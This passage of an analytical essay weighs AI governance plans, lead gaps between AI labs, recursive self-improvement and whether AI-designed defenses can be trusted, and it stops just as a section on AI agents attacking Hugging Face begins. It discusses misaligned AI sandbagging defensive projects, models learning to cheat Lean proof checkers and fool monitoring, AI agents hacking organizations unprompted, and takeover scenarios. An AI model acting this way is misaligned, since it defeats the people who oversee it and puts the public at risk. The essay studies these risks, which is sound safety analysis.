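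Monitoring chips and researchers could help an authoritarian government. Scher and colleagues concede this but consider the alternative worse, because without a treaty perhaps one to ten people could end up controlling the first superintelligence. They would limit the monitoring with narrow rules and shared international control. That doesn't fully address Buterin's concern about central power, because their treaty would put the United States and China in charge of its executive council. The soft pause would give nobody the right to approve one company's research and forbid another's.

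The draft treaty and the soft pause need some of the same preparations, including a chip register and inspectors who can visit the chips. Scher and colleagues suggest starting with transparency and building up to the full treaty. Governments could take those first steps without deciding in advance whether they would ever stop AI development.

### Slowing down together

Under Plan A, the United States and China would let AI keep improving, but spread the progress over about a decade. Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote the plan, told Axios' *First look* (2026) that the alternative was the same development in a single year. The two countries would jointly control the supply of new chips, trace the existing ones, and move them to data centers where each side could inspect the other's work. In the mid-2030s they would pause once AIs were about as capable as the best human experts, and use those AIs to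 work on alignment.

| | Soft pause | MIRI's draft treaty | Plan A |
|---|---|---|---|
| **When it begins** | After a warning sign | As soon as governments agree | Around 2030 |
| **What it limits** | Nearly all use of industrial AI chips | Large training runs and some research | How capable AIs may become |
| **How long it lasts** | One to two years | Possibly decades | About ten years, or longer if alignment remains unsolved |
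| **How governments enforce it** | Chips stop without weekly signatures | Inspections, then sanctions and stronger measures | Each side can destroy the other's data centers |

The AI Futures Project estimates that the two governments could trace 98.5 percent of existing chips. Alexander reports that if China or the United States hid the other 1.5 percent and used them for a secret project, that country would need more than a decade to build a decisive advantage. That is one reason the plan doesn't last longer. However, *Additional research for Plan A* says that team members had different intuitions about secret projects and remain substantially unsure.

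Plan A has a similar lock to Buterin's. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* explains that the United States would put nearly all its data centers in Mongolia, where China could easily destroy them, and that American chips would need regular encrypted messages from China to keep running. China would put its data centers in Canada on the same terms. Withholding Buterin's signatures would stop everyone at once, but under Plan A, China could stop American chips while Chinese chips kept running, at least until the United States retaliated.

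Forethought worries that the plan would make a breakdown far more dangerous. The plan would pause software progress in about 2030, but the world would have roughly 100 times as much computing power by 2033 and another 100 times as much by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase would make a runaway cycle of AIs improving AI about five times as fast. A cycle that would have taken a year in 2030 could therefore take about two weeks in 2033 and 14 hours in 2040.

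If signatures lasted a week, cheaters could finish about half of the two-week cycle, and all of the 14-hour one, before the chips stopped. Even a much faster shutdown would depend on inspectors noticing the violation within hours. Cheaters might also have disabled the locks in advance, and they could keep sending the AI's weights and the latest methods to a safe place until the data centers shut down.

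The other country might also decide not to act. If China caught the United States cheating, it would have to choose between a race and the certain loss of both countries' data centers. Destroying them might not help China win, because the United States could rebuild from its hidden copies. To prevent a very quick recovery, China would also have to destroy chip factories and much of the new robot industry. Forethought points out that Nvidia has already persuaded the American government to remove export controls on its chips, and expects far greater pressure against destroying most of the economy.

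The soft pause is more believable because withholding a signature would break nothing, and the bodies could resume signing if they turned out to be wrong. Forethought instead suggests having reliable AI systems bomb data centers automatically when they detect a violation. That would remove the hesitation, but an AI that could deceive those systems might get them to bomb its rivals.

Forethought leans toward reversing the plan at the start, so that governments would freeze the supply of chips and let software improve slowly. This would leave much less unused computing power for a cheater to use. Governments could also change their minds more easily, since building data centers later is easier than persuading people to destroy them. But software leaks to secret projects more readily than chips do. Smaller models might also have to reason in a form that people can't read, while larger ones could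 reason in plain language.

### Would governments agree?

Plan A has no fixed procedure for settling disputes. In one of its examples, a Chinese company makes a discovery in 2031 that would let AIs keep learning after their release. American officials want to ban it and Chinese officials don't, so the two presidents argue, threaten each other and agree on a ban. The LessWrong critique of Plan A objects that countries won't make their economies so vulnerable to each other without clear rules for handling such disputes. Kokotajlo answered that he would welcome a better procedure, but that open research and case-by-case bargaining would still be better than the present situation.

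The critique also objects to how much governments could see. Inspectors would be able to read the unencrypted text of most AI use, and by then people might rely on AI to run businesses, design products and plan election campaigns. Kokotajlo replied that the plan could still work if much more AI use were private. Buterin's proposal avoids the problem because a chip can check a signature without revealing anything about its work.

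Whether China would want an agreement depends partly on who is ahead. Alexander expects China to welcome an enforced tie because it is losing the race. The critique puts the American lead at perhaps eight months and notes that China is ahead in batteries, electricity, industrial robots and much else, so Chinese leaders may not think they need an agreement. Forethought worries that Plan A would help China catch up and leave it in a stronger position if the deal collapsed.

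Such agreements often collapse. Alexander points out that the START treaties limited American and Russian nuclear weapons for decades, but the last one expired in 2026 after the two countries fell out over Ukraine. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran barely lasted two years. A soft pause would need to last only one or two years, but governments would have to maintain the inspections and the locks for as long as they wanted the option to pause.

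Kokotajlo and his colleagues give Plan A or something like it a 5 to 20 percent chance, and he sees about a 15 percent chance of total catastrophe even if it happens. He now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match the rules. Scher and colleagues estimate that a pause by the United States alone might gain only about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. But Kokotajlo argues that Chinese progress largely builds on American progress, so slowing American progress would also slow China's. If he is right, an American pause could last somewhat longer than six months before China took the lead.

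## How far ahead the leading AI would be

An AI six months behind the leader could be slightly weaker or far too weak to compete, depending on how fast the leader is improving. Buterin's strategy of relying on the second-strongest AI works only if the capability gap stays small.

### Three kinds of growth

In the 80,000 Hours interview, Buterin described three ways the race could go. If every AI grows exponentially, with its abilities doubling at regular intervals, the ratio between the leader and its rivals stays the same. If growth is faster than exponential, so that each doubling takes less time than the one before, a small lead turns into a large one. In the worst case, one developer makes a sudden leap, perhaps by discovering nanotechnology, a much better algorithm or a way to get 100 times as much computing power. It could then use that discovery to find all the other improvements before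 anyone else, and take over everything. Buterin doubted that the competitors would stay close together, because so much was unknown.

If capability doubles every *D* months and the leader is *L* months ahead, then the leader is

2^(*L*/*D*)

times as capable as its rival.

| Lead | Doubling every 12 months | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.2 times | 1.7 times | 8 times |
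| 6 months | 1.4 times | 2.8 times | 64 times |

The length of task that AIs can do on their own now doubles roughly every four months, according to Globaia, a website that charts AI progress. The table shows how quickly a gap can grow, but it doesn't measure how much power the leader would have, because an AI that can handle tasks 2.8 times as long isn't necessarily 2.8 times as good at hacking a power station or winning a war.

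The capability gap can also grow while the rival stays the same number of months behind. Suppose a rival follows the same path as the leader, three months later. While capability doubles every four months, the leader is 1.7 times as capable. Then the leader's AIs get good enough to speed up its research, and its capability starts to double every month. When the rival reaches that point three months later, the leader is 8 times as capable. If both companies had sped up on the same day, perhaps because someone published the new method, the ratio would have stayed at 1.7.

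### How large a lead is decisive

Kokotajlo fears that a six-month lead would be too much. He would be more optimistic if several American companies stayed within three months of the leader even while AI was rapidly improving itself. At least one of those companies would also need an aligned AI, which he thinks is unlikely because they are racing.

He also expects the extra work of aligning an AI, known as the "alignment tax", to take more than three months. A careful company that started one month behind and took four more months to align its AI would end up five months behind. The leading AI would then be about 2.4 times as capable as the careful company's if capability doubled every four months, and 32 times as capable if it doubled every month. So a misaligned AI could be well ahead of an aligned one even if the companies building them started out nearly level. The tax would matter less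 if governments required every company to do this work.

Davidson replies that a six-month lead matters little when defenses and takeovers both take years. This argument is stronger if physical industry grows more slowly than software. If an AI's robot factories doubled in number every year, a six-month head start would give it only 1.4 times as many as its rival. Suppose the leader needed three years to build an army that could conquer everyone, and the rival needed two years to install air filters and secure its networks. Even if the rival started six months after the leader, it could finish six months before the leader's army was ready.

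But the leader might not need an army. Better persuasion could work within days, and if the leader used it to arrange a merger, no rival would be left to install the filters. Kokotajlo also expects industry to grow much faster once superintelligence runs it. If robot factories doubled every month, the six-month head start would give the leader 64 times as many factories, and Davidson's two years would be far too long.

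A small gap isn't enough by itself either, since the closely matched AIs in AI 2027 are all misaligned and join forces.

### Gaps between released models

Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 had the highest score for about a year after its release in March 2023. The longest lead since then was a little over three months, by OpenAI's o1. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the lead has changed 17 times since February 2024, and the typical model has held it for about seven weeks.

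The margins are often small too. ProPakistani reported that when Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 took the lead in 2026, it scored 161 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 160. The top score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI, so one point equals less than a month of progress. A one-point lead is also too small to measure reliably, since Epoch's range for GPT-5.5 Pro is about 156 to 167.

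This seems to support Buterin, but the seven-week figure is for models, not companies, so a new OpenAI model can take the lead from an older OpenAI model. Globaia, which uses Epoch's data, counts only 12 times that the record passed from one laboratory to another.

A company can stay ahead for longer than any one of its models, as OpenAI did with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI released the first ones in September 2024. In Epoch's list of record-setting reasoning models, the first from another company is Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, released at the end of March 2025. OpenAI therefore led for more than six months, although its o1 model led for only about half that time.

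Reasoning models are also a mild example of Buterin's sudden leap. Since they appeared, the top score has risen more than twice as fast as the scores of non-reasoning models, which have gained about 6 points a year. But OpenAI's lead didn't let it take over, and its competitors soon had reasoning models too. That is encouraging, although OpenAI's models at the time were much less able to help it find the next improvement than more advanced models would be.

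#### How far behind are open models?

Buterin also wants people outside the leading companies to have access to capable AI. Many of them would use open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Epoch AI compared the best open-weight model on each day from January 1 to May 28, 2026 with earlier record-holding models, and found that open models were four months behind on average. Its previous estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months.

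The four-month figure is generous to open models because Epoch counted one as having caught up if the older record-holder was not clearly better, given the uncertainty in the scores. When Epoch required the open model to have the higher score, the gap grew to six months. The average difference in scores was 8 points, or about seven months of progress at the recent rate.

More recent measurements of particular skills also suggest a gap of about half a year. The table includes figures from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), and a Lyptus Research study that The Decoder describes.

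| What was compared | How far open models were behind |
|---|---|
| Overall ability, early 2026 (Epoch AI) | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| Working out furniture assembly from photographs, September 2026 (Epoch AI) | About 7 months |
| Hacking and computer security, October 2026 (Epoch AI) | 6 to 7 months |
| Hacking and computer security (AISI) | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 |
| Hacking, by length of task (Lyptus Research) | 5.7 months |

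Lyptus also found that the length of the hacking tasks that AIs can complete doubles every 5.7 months. By the formula above, the best closed models could handle tasks twice as long as the best open ones can.

The gap can look very different on individual tests. GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a test of finding known security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). It came behind both on a test of turning flaws into working attacks. Epoch's combined score for computer security still put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the best closed models. CAISI, the American government's center for testing AI, judged GLM-5.3's predecessor, GLM-5.2, significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models.

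A hospital that relied on an open model to find flaws in its own software would therefore be about half a year behind the best AI. But the gap can also help the hospital. AISI points out that defenders who can use the best closed models have time to prepare before similar abilities become available to everyone without the same safeguards. A lead is useful against criminals when the companies that hold it help defenders, but it becomes dangerous if the leading AI is itself the attacker.

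### Models that companies keep to themselves

Epoch gives two reasons why the true gap between open and closed models may be larger than its estimate. Open models tend to do worse on private tests, probably because their developers work harder to raise scores on public ones. The leading companies also don't always release their best models, for reasons of safety, business or competition. For example, Epoch lists Google DeepMind's AI co-mathematician as unreleased and has no ECI score for it. Axios reported in August 2026 that some American companies were slowing their releases because of security risks.

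Secrecy widens a company's lead over a rival only if the company holds back more than the rival does. Suppose a company's latest public model is one month ahead of its rival's. If the company also has a secret model four months ahead of its public one, and the rival has none, its real lead is five months. If both have such secret models, its lead is still one month. In both cases, though, secrecy puts the leader further ahead of ordinary users and small companies.

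The rapid changes at the top of the index make it less likely that one company has had a large secret lead all along, because it would have had to let rivals repeatedly outscore it. The public scores can't rule out that a company chose to do that, or that it released just enough to stay competitive. A company whose AIs were speeding up its own research would have a good reason to keep them to itself.

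### Could AI research speed itself up?

Whether the gaps stay small depends largely on whether AI starts to improve AI. In 2025, Davidson and Thomas Houlden modeled how quick and how big a "software intelligence explosion" would be, meaning a burst of progress that comes from better software, without more chips.

A more capable AI can help find better algorithms, which in turn make AI more capable. But improvements get harder to find. In industries from farming to semiconductors, steady progress has required more and more research. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) asked whether AI's help is enough to overcome this. They call progress a self-sustaining acceleration if it keeps speeding up even when the number of researchers and the amount of computing power stay fixed.

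Their rough calculation can be put in three steps:

1. AI algorithms have become about three times as efficient each year, while the effort that companies put into research has also roughly tripled. So doubling efficiency has required about twice the research effort.
2. Doubling efficiency raises a model's ECI score by about 4.5 points.
3. For AI to keep up the pace without more people or chips, those 4.5 points would have to make research about twice as productive. That works out at roughly 15 percent for each point.

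Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7. Anthropic would therefore reach the threshold if switching to the newer model made its research 15 percent more productive.

Cunningham and colleagues think the real figure is lower. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when it wasn't clear that AI helped engineers at all. Anthropic's staff have since reported that AI makes them four times as productive, or about 9 percent for each of the 16 points. Technical workers surveyed by METR, a nonprofit that measures AI abilities, reported being 1.4 to 2 times as productive, which works out to only 2 to 4 percent a point. To average 15 percent a point, AI would have had to make research more than nine times as productive.

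The conclusion is sensitive to the numbers in the first step. Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate that algorithms become ten times as efficient each year. If that is right and everything else stays the same, the threshold falls to about 7 percent, below Anthropic's reported gains. But research effort has probably grown faster too now that AIs do some of the work, which would push the threshold back up. The 9 percent is also an average since early 2025, and Cunningham and colleagues expect the benefit of each extra point to be increasing.

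The threshold separates two of Buterin's cases from a more hopeful possibility that he left out. Above it, progress is faster than exponential and leads grow. Below it, progress would gradually slow if companies stopped adding people and chips, and a rival following the same path would gain on the leader. Exponential growth, which preserves the ratio between leader and rival, requires either being exactly at the threshold or steadily adding researchers and chips, which is what the industry has relied on so far.

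#### Why an acceleration might run out

Even if AI progress began to speed itself up, the acceleration might not last. If training an AI required two stages that each cost $50 million, an AI that was very good at improving only the first stage could cut that stage's cost to $5 million, bringing the total down to $55 million. The company would progress quickly for a while, but even if the first stage became free, training would still cost $50 million until somebody improved the second.

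A shortage of chips could also slow research. In 2024 OpenAI used about 90 percent of its research computing power for experiments and only the rest for the final training of its models, according to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite. An AI might think of a thousand promising experiments in a day and have enough chips for only ten. Some new algorithms work well only at a large scale, so a company that discovered them would have to wait for more hardware to get the full benefit. Building that hardware takes time, and local opposition stopped at least 20 American data center projects in the first three months of 2026.

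If chips are the main limit, a rival with as many chips as the leader shouldn't fall far behind. But the leader could earn more from its better AI and buy more chips. Cunningham and colleagues think this kind of economic feedback already happens within companies, though it works more slowly than improvements in software.

AI might also get much better at AI research without getting much better at everything else, because a computer can quickly check whether a program runs faster but not whether a military plan would succeed. This would help Davidson's side, since the leader's AI might be superhuman at programming but no better than an ordinary general at military planning. The protection could be temporary, because that AI might discover how to make one that learns unfamiliar jobs quickly.

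In a note published by METR (2026), two of the economists who worked on the paper say that the evidence for these limits isn't overwhelming and that they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. They consider the effect of more capable AI on the speed of algorithmic progress the most uncertain part of their model. If that effect is strong, Cunningham and colleagues warn, companies with only slightly different technical skill could end up with very different amounts of power.

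### What the laboratories report

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a company that gives more and more of AI development to AI. It says that this could eventually lead to an AI that designs its own successor without help, but that "we are not there yet". Cunningham and colleagues collected several figures from Anthropic and OpenAI that point in the same direction:

- Anthropic's engineers each merged about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.
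- Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than Anthropic's human researchers 64 percent of the time in April 2026. Claude models released in 2025 did so 50 percent of the time.
- The share of OpenAI's research computing power that went to running coding AIs grew 100-fold in the six months to July 2026.

None of these figures directly measures how much faster AI research is going. An engineer who merges eight times as much code doesn't necessarily make eight times as many discoveries, and some of the code may be unnecessary. OpenAI's figure shows how much computing power it devotes to coding AIs, but not what it gets in return. The figure also started from a low base of 1 percent or less, since a share that grew 100-fold can't have started any higher.

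Anthropic's estimate of a fourfold productivity gain is based on what its staff believe, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely too high. People can badly misjudge how much AI helps them, and a 2025 study found that AI made experienced programmers slower. Today's models are much better, so that result is weak evidence of their effect now, but it is a good reason to prefer experiments to surveys.

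In tests of AI research skills, AIs generally beat people who have between 8 and 40 hours to make a program run more efficiently, but they often fail at complicated debugging. Doing both well would speed up only the labor part of research. A company whose programmers worked four times as fast would not make discoveries four times as fast if they spent most of the day waiting for experiments to finish.

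Forecasters disagree about how much AI progress will speed up. In a 2025 METR study, experts gave a median 20 percent chance that the growth rate of effective computing power, which combines more chips with better algorithms, would triple by 2029. Forecasters with excellent track records gave it 8 percent. In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60 percent chance that an AI will be able to build its own successor by the end of 2028. His estimate is compatible with the lower ones, because an AI could build its successor without tripling that growth rate.

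### Evidence that would favor each side

Kokotajlo's fears would look more justified if one company stayed far ahead or if progress sped up without a matching increase in people and chips. Buterin and Davidson could be more confident if rivals kept catching up and physical work remained slow.

| What to watch | Would favor Kokotajlo | Would favor Buterin and Davidson |
|---|---|---|
| Top ECI score | Rises much faster than 14 points a year without faster growth in staff and chips | Keeps its present pace or slows down |
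| Lead of one company over its nearest rival | Six months or more, counting unreleased models | A few weeks, even after a major discovery |
| Gain in research productivity for each ECI point | Above about 15 percent and rising | Well below 15 percent, or limited to programming |
| Extra time needed to align an AI | More than three months | A few weeks, or a delay that every company shares |
| Growth of robot factories | Doubling within months | Doubling over years |

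Outsiders can follow the public scores and count factories, but the companies hold most of the other information. Cunningham and colleagues want them to publish how much they spend on researchers, experiments and AI labor, and how much of their technical progress comes from AI. The best evidence would come from experiments that gave some research teams more capable AIs than others. An easier method would be to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice as many researchers, twice as many chips, or both. Companies could also let independent testers measure their best unreleased models, since a company might otherwise build a six-month lead before outsiders noticed.

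## Whether defenses designed by AI can be trusted

A second AI close behind the leader helps only if people can rely on what it builds. By the time superintelligence existed, AIs would be designing the best filters, vaccines and secure software, and people would have the most reason to doubt the AIs that were best at it. Demski wrote in the discussion under Kokotajlo's repost that if one particular defense would block a takeover, the AIs could fail to produce it or produce a poor version.

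### Defenses that never get built

Davidson asked whether an AI could hold back in this way without being caught. If OpenBrain's staff noticed that it had missed an insight it should have had, they could train it to stop holding back, and the training might even remove its misalignment.

Kokotajlo thought a misaligned AI could run plenty of showy defensive projects, neglect only the ones that would stop it, and easily hide that neglect. He compared this to OpenAI, arguing that if its leaders cared a great deal about preventing concentrations of power, they would invest in better ways of governing their own company and lobby to make these compulsory for every company. They don't, but this doesn't look suspicious, because there is no consensus that they obviously should.

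Davidson then proposed a test in which OpenBrain's employees would ask an AI for the 50 most promising ways to speed up defense, and human experts would separately draw up their own 50. If the experts had a great idea that the AI had missed, that would be some evidence of misalignment, and the company could train the AI not to leave such ideas out. Davidson doubted that OpenBrain would go to this much trouble, and he wasn't sure how much it would help.

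Kokotajlo applied the same test to OpenAI. Outside experts could list the ten best ways to keep an AI company from gaining unaccountable power, and OpenAI would quite plausibly be doing none of them. He didn't think complaining about this would change anything. OpenBrain's employees would not want to die, but they couldn't tell an AI with somewhat different priorities from one that meant them harm. Some would decide it was evil but fail to convince the rest.

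Employees who see the same omissions might disagree about a shutdown because they began with different levels of suspicion. Suppose an honest AI would miss a given idea 30 percent of the time and a misaligned one 60 percent. An employee who initially puts the chance of misalignment at 10 percent should raise it to 18 percent after one omission and to 47 percent after three independent ones. A colleague who starts at 1 percent should reach only about 7 percent after all three. Both have reasoned correctly, but only the first is likely to want a shutdown. The omissions would be stronger evidence of misalignment if the AI missed few good ideas in other fields, so the employees should also ask it for 50 ideas about something harmless, such as batteries.

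Finnveden thought the comparison with OpenAI could support Davidson. He argued that a few nonprofits would have little effect on OpenAI, but the American government and most of civil society together would have a substantial effect, and that OpenBrain's position relative to its own AIs is more like that of the government and civil society. Kokotajlo conceded that this was fair if everyone at OpenBrain distrusted the AI. He had been imagining leaders who trusted it and worried about competitors, terrorists and China, with only a few lower-level employees suspicious of it.

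Davidson and Kokotajlo were also talking about different AIs. Davidson's example was Agent-1, an early system whose ideas human experts could still judge, while Kokotajlo had in mind Agent-5 and its successors. Even with Agent-1, the test would reveal an omission only if humans could think of the missing idea themselves. It also wouldn't stop an AI from listing a good idea and then doing the work badly, so people would need some way to check the finished product.

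### Software that comes with a proof

*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) bases its strategy on the fact that a mathematical proof can be far easier to check than to find. Finding one may require searching through an enormous number of possibilities, but a simple program can check each step, and one such program is only 300 lines long. People could therefore accept a proof from an AI they didn't trust, because no amount of intelligence lets an AI prove something false.

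*Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example of what such a proof guarantees. A program keeps accounts for a bank, and its specification, the formal statement of what it has to do, includes a rule that creating an account that doesn't exist yet gives it a balance of zero. An AI writes the program and proves that it follows the rule, and the checker confirms this for every possible account and every possible state of the bank's records.

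But that rule alone would permit a program that emptied everyone else's account whenever a new customer joined. It would also permit a program that reported every account as already existing, because then the rule would never apply. The bank needs more rules to exclude these programs, and a misaligned AI could take advantage if people forgot one. Ye and colleagues reviewed all their specifications by hand and still missed several errors. They found these errors by letting AIs submit proofs that a specification was impossible to satisfy or that a sample program was wrong.

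Tegmark and Omohundro would therefore keep humans in charge of the specification, with AI helping to make it complete. AI could write the program and the proof, but not the checker. Tegmark calls this division of labor "vericoding" in a later talk, *Provably Safe AI*.

#### Mistakes in the checker

Ruthenis's warning that a superintelligence would exploit bugs in proof checkers looks more realistic after 2026. The proof language Lean checks every proof with a small central program called the kernel. *The Equational Theories Project* (2025) explains that a kernel bug that lets someone prove one falsehood lets them prove anything, because every statement follows from a contradiction. The paper describes such bugs as rare.

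Lean's developers fixed two kernel bugs within a week in July 2026. According to release notes from Lean (2026), Patrick Hulin found the first with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but it did not affect Comparator, the tool the developers recommend for checking proofs that may be dishonest. Ramana Kumar found the second, which did affect Comparator. A separately written checker called nanoda didn't have the same bug, but Lean reports that Kumar showed how a single false proof could exploit both the kernel's bug and an unrelated one in nanoda. Later in the year, Lean's developers fixed three more kernel problems that OpenAI had reported after AI testing. *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$* (2026) reports that an OpenAI agent had used one of them to prove a falsehood in two different ways.

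The same AIs that find these bugs can help people fix them. In *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, Philipp (2026) had AI agents write new checkers for solvers, programs that search for answers to logical problems. This departs from Tegmark and Omohundro's rule that AI should not write the checker, but each new checker came with its own proof and a list of what people still had to trust. Philipp found errors in three existing proof checkers and five solvers. Adding independent checkers makes cheating harder, because a false proof has to get past all of them, but people still have to trust something that nothing else checks.

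#### From programs to the physical world

A proof about the bank's program doesn't cover the chips that run the program, so Tegmark and Omohundro want hardware that only runs programs with a proof of safety and erases its secret keys when someone tampers with it.

They would extend the approach to drones and DNA synthesis machines, which would act only after receiving a proof that the action was safe. They argue that computers have a finite number of states, so if no proof of safety exists, there must be some way to violate safety, and a sufficiently powerful AI may find it. This is a good reason to want a proof, but it doesn't show that anyone can write one for a machine that interacts with human bodies.

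Andrew Dickson, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, doubts that anyone can prove that a defense designed by AI is safe. Engineers used formal verification to check the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars, but the proofs didn't cover the landing itself or the possibility of a faulty transistor in the computer. About half of Mars missions have failed, and Dickson cites an analysis that attributes roughly 20 percent of the risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would have lowered the failure rate from about 50 percent to about 40 percent.

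Safety is even harder to prove in biology. Dickson argues that proving a new DNA sequence harmless would require simulating years of its effects on a human body. In 2022, researchers could simulate 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, and a human body has an estimated 36 trillion cells. He also points out that a buyer with a valid proof about a synthesis machine could have no easy way to tell whether the machine in the laboratory was the one the proof described.

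A reader objected that Dickson had chosen an unnecessarily difficult target. A synthesis machine could instead come with a proof that it can't make certain listed pathogens, and proving this wouldn't require simulating the body. That would help against a terrorist who wanted smallpox, but a superintelligence could design something that wasn't on the list.

Even the critics support verified software. Dickson recommends it for power plants and water treatment, and *Formal Verification is Overrated* supports using AI to write it but doesn't consider it a substitute for work on AI safety. Buterin's claim that software security will eventually favor defenders needs only this more modest use of proofs, but his plans for defending against disease and physical attack need something other than verified software.

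### How much verified software could AI write by 2026?

In *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (February 2026), Leo de Moura, Lean's chief architect, described a 100,000-line compiler that Anthropic's AI agents had written in two weeks for less than $20,000. A compiler translates programs into instructions a computer can run, so a flaw in one can affect every program it translates. De Moura wrote that AI could not yet prove such a compiler correct. A month later, in *Lean* (2026), he wrote that the verified compression library "was not expected to be possible yet".

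AI systems improved quickly at proving theorems about programs and definitions that people had already written. In *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification*, Kan (2026) gave this work to an agent based on Claude Opus 4.7. The agent proved, without help from a human expert, all 318 theorems in a collection where earlier AI systems had proved barely one in eight.

AIs did less well when they had to write a whole program and prove it correct. Ye and colleagues gave them 43 projects with 2,705 specifications in total, based on real software such as blockchain protocols and distributed systems. The best agent completed 27 projects but could not prove any specifications in the hardest ones. Many failures involved rules that several parts of a program had to obey together. Agents tried to prove each rule separately instead of building up shared results, and sometimes rewrote one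 part in a way that broke a proof elsewhere. To prevent cheating, Ye and colleagues rejected any proof that relied on an assumption the agent had added itself.

*Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software* (2026) avoids the difficulty of writing a specification by using an existing program as the standard. Agents write a faster version and prove that it does the same thing. A hospital could speed up its records system this way without worrying that the AI had slipped in a new flaw, but the faster version would keep any flaw in the old system's behavior.

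### An air filter that people can measure

Nobody can prove a theorem about the air in a school, but people can measure it. Suppose an AI designs a purifier that is supposed to clean a volume of air equal to the whole classroom five times an hour. If the air mixes well, the share of particles left after *t* hours should be

e^(−5*t*)

or about 8 percent after half an hour. A technician can release harmless particles, count them for 30 minutes and compare the result with the prediction. The technician doesn't need to understand the design or trust the designer.

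A city with 20,000 purifiers could test a random sample. If 1 percent were defective, a sample of 100 would miss the problem about 37 percent of the time, and a sample of 300 only 5 percent of the time.

Measurement is less reliable if the device can behave differently later. A purifier with an internet connection could pass every test and switch off on the day of an attack, so the city should buy one with a plain fan and a switch. A commenter called Viliam suggested that an AI could invent a virus and then make filters that stopped every virus except that one. This would be hard with a simple fiber filter, which doesn't work by recognizing viruses. It would be much easier with a sensor that looks for suspicious genetic sequences, because the AI could leave a sequence out of the search. Vaccines are also harder to check than filters, since success against today's germs may be little evidence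 of protection against a germ the AI hasn't released yet.

The city also couldn't tell from particle measurements alone whether the purifiers reduce infections. It would have to compare illness in schools with and without them, which could take a whole winter.

### A research plan that nobody can check

Suppose a government gives an AI $10 billion to spend on defenses against engineered disease over ten years. The AI puts $6 billion into vaccine factories, $3.9 billion into air filters and $100 million into sensors for unfamiliar germs. It says the sensors raise too many false alarms to justify more spending. Every factory opens on time, and every filter passes its tests.

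The plan might be excellent, or the AI might have deliberately underfunded the one project that would have exposed its weapon. An honest expert could easily have made the same choice. Nobody can repeat the ten years with more money for sensors, and the attack may have happened by the time the result is clear.

The government could break the plan into shorter stages and ask the AI to predict the results of each. If it repeatedly underestimated what sensors could do, officials would have a reason to worry. They could also reserve a fifth of the money for projects chosen by human experts. That would waste up to $2 billion if the AI was honest and right, but it would stop the AI from blocking an idea just by ranking it low. The experts would still need to build their sensors without much help from the AI.

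The simpler parts of Buterin's program depend less on trust in the AI that designs them. People can use a fan, a filter or a short verified program without trusting its designer, but they would have to trust the designer of a new vaccine technology or a national research strategy. Kokotajlo's fear is most convincing where people need the AI's judgment about what to build.

### What would settle the matter

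Researchers could try Davidson's test on existing AIs. One team would secretly instruct some copies of an AI to leave out the most useful defensive ideas, and experts would then try to identify those copies by reading each copy's list of 50 ideas. If the experts usually succeeded and agreed with one another, Kokotajlo's doubts about consensus would look less serious. Repeating the test with stronger AIs would show whether the experts succeeded less often as the AIs surpassed them. An AI told to withhold ideas might do so less skillfully than one with its own reasons, so the experts' failure would be more informative than their success.

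*Can You Hear the Shape of a Lean Soundness Bug?* describes a $256 bet between two specialists, Max and Thomas, on whether a flawed AI-written proof of a significant result will fool experts within a year. To count, the proof must pass Comparator, at least two experienced Lean programmers must discuss it, and the flaw must go unnoticed for at least 48 hours.

Max expects this to happen because AI companies increasingly train their models on Lean proofs, which tends to produce models that cheat when cheating is rewarded. He thinks it is unclear whether OpenAI was looking for all the kernel bugs it reported, or whether its models came across some while cheating in training. A model that learned to fool both the kernel and the company's monitoring might also be good at fooling people. Thomas expects more bugs too, but he thinks experts will catch the cheats quickly, because they can inspect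 a suspicious proof in many ways and a trick that gets past one inspection tends to fail another. Kumar used his bug to publish a fake disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous unsolved problem about whole numbers, and reviewers, including Claude, could tell it was a cheat.

Both agree that a win for Max would indicate serious misalignment and an urgent need to harden Lean. A win for Thomas would be harder to interpret, because he also wins if a false proof goes undetected for the whole year.

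## How defenses have fared against AI agents so far

A defense that people can trust still has to arrive in time. In the discussion under Kokotajlo's repost, Yudkowsky challenged people who expect defensive AI to stay ahead as long as progress is gradual. His example was AI-induced psychosis, the delusions that some chatbot users develop during long conversations.

Developers might not have needed a major technical advance to build an AI that talks people out of such delusions before the first cases appeared, since a chatbot that can reinforce a delusion may also be able to argue against one. But somebody would have had to foresee the harm, pay for the work and get the AI to people who didn't think anything was wrong with them. His opponents could answer that defenses only have to arrive before the harm is too great to undo, even if that is after the first victim.

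In 2026, AI agents broke into real organizations' computers without anyone telling them to. None of these agents was superintelligent, so a smarter attacker would probably beat the defenses that failed against them and might also beat the ones that stopped them.

### The attack on Hugging Face

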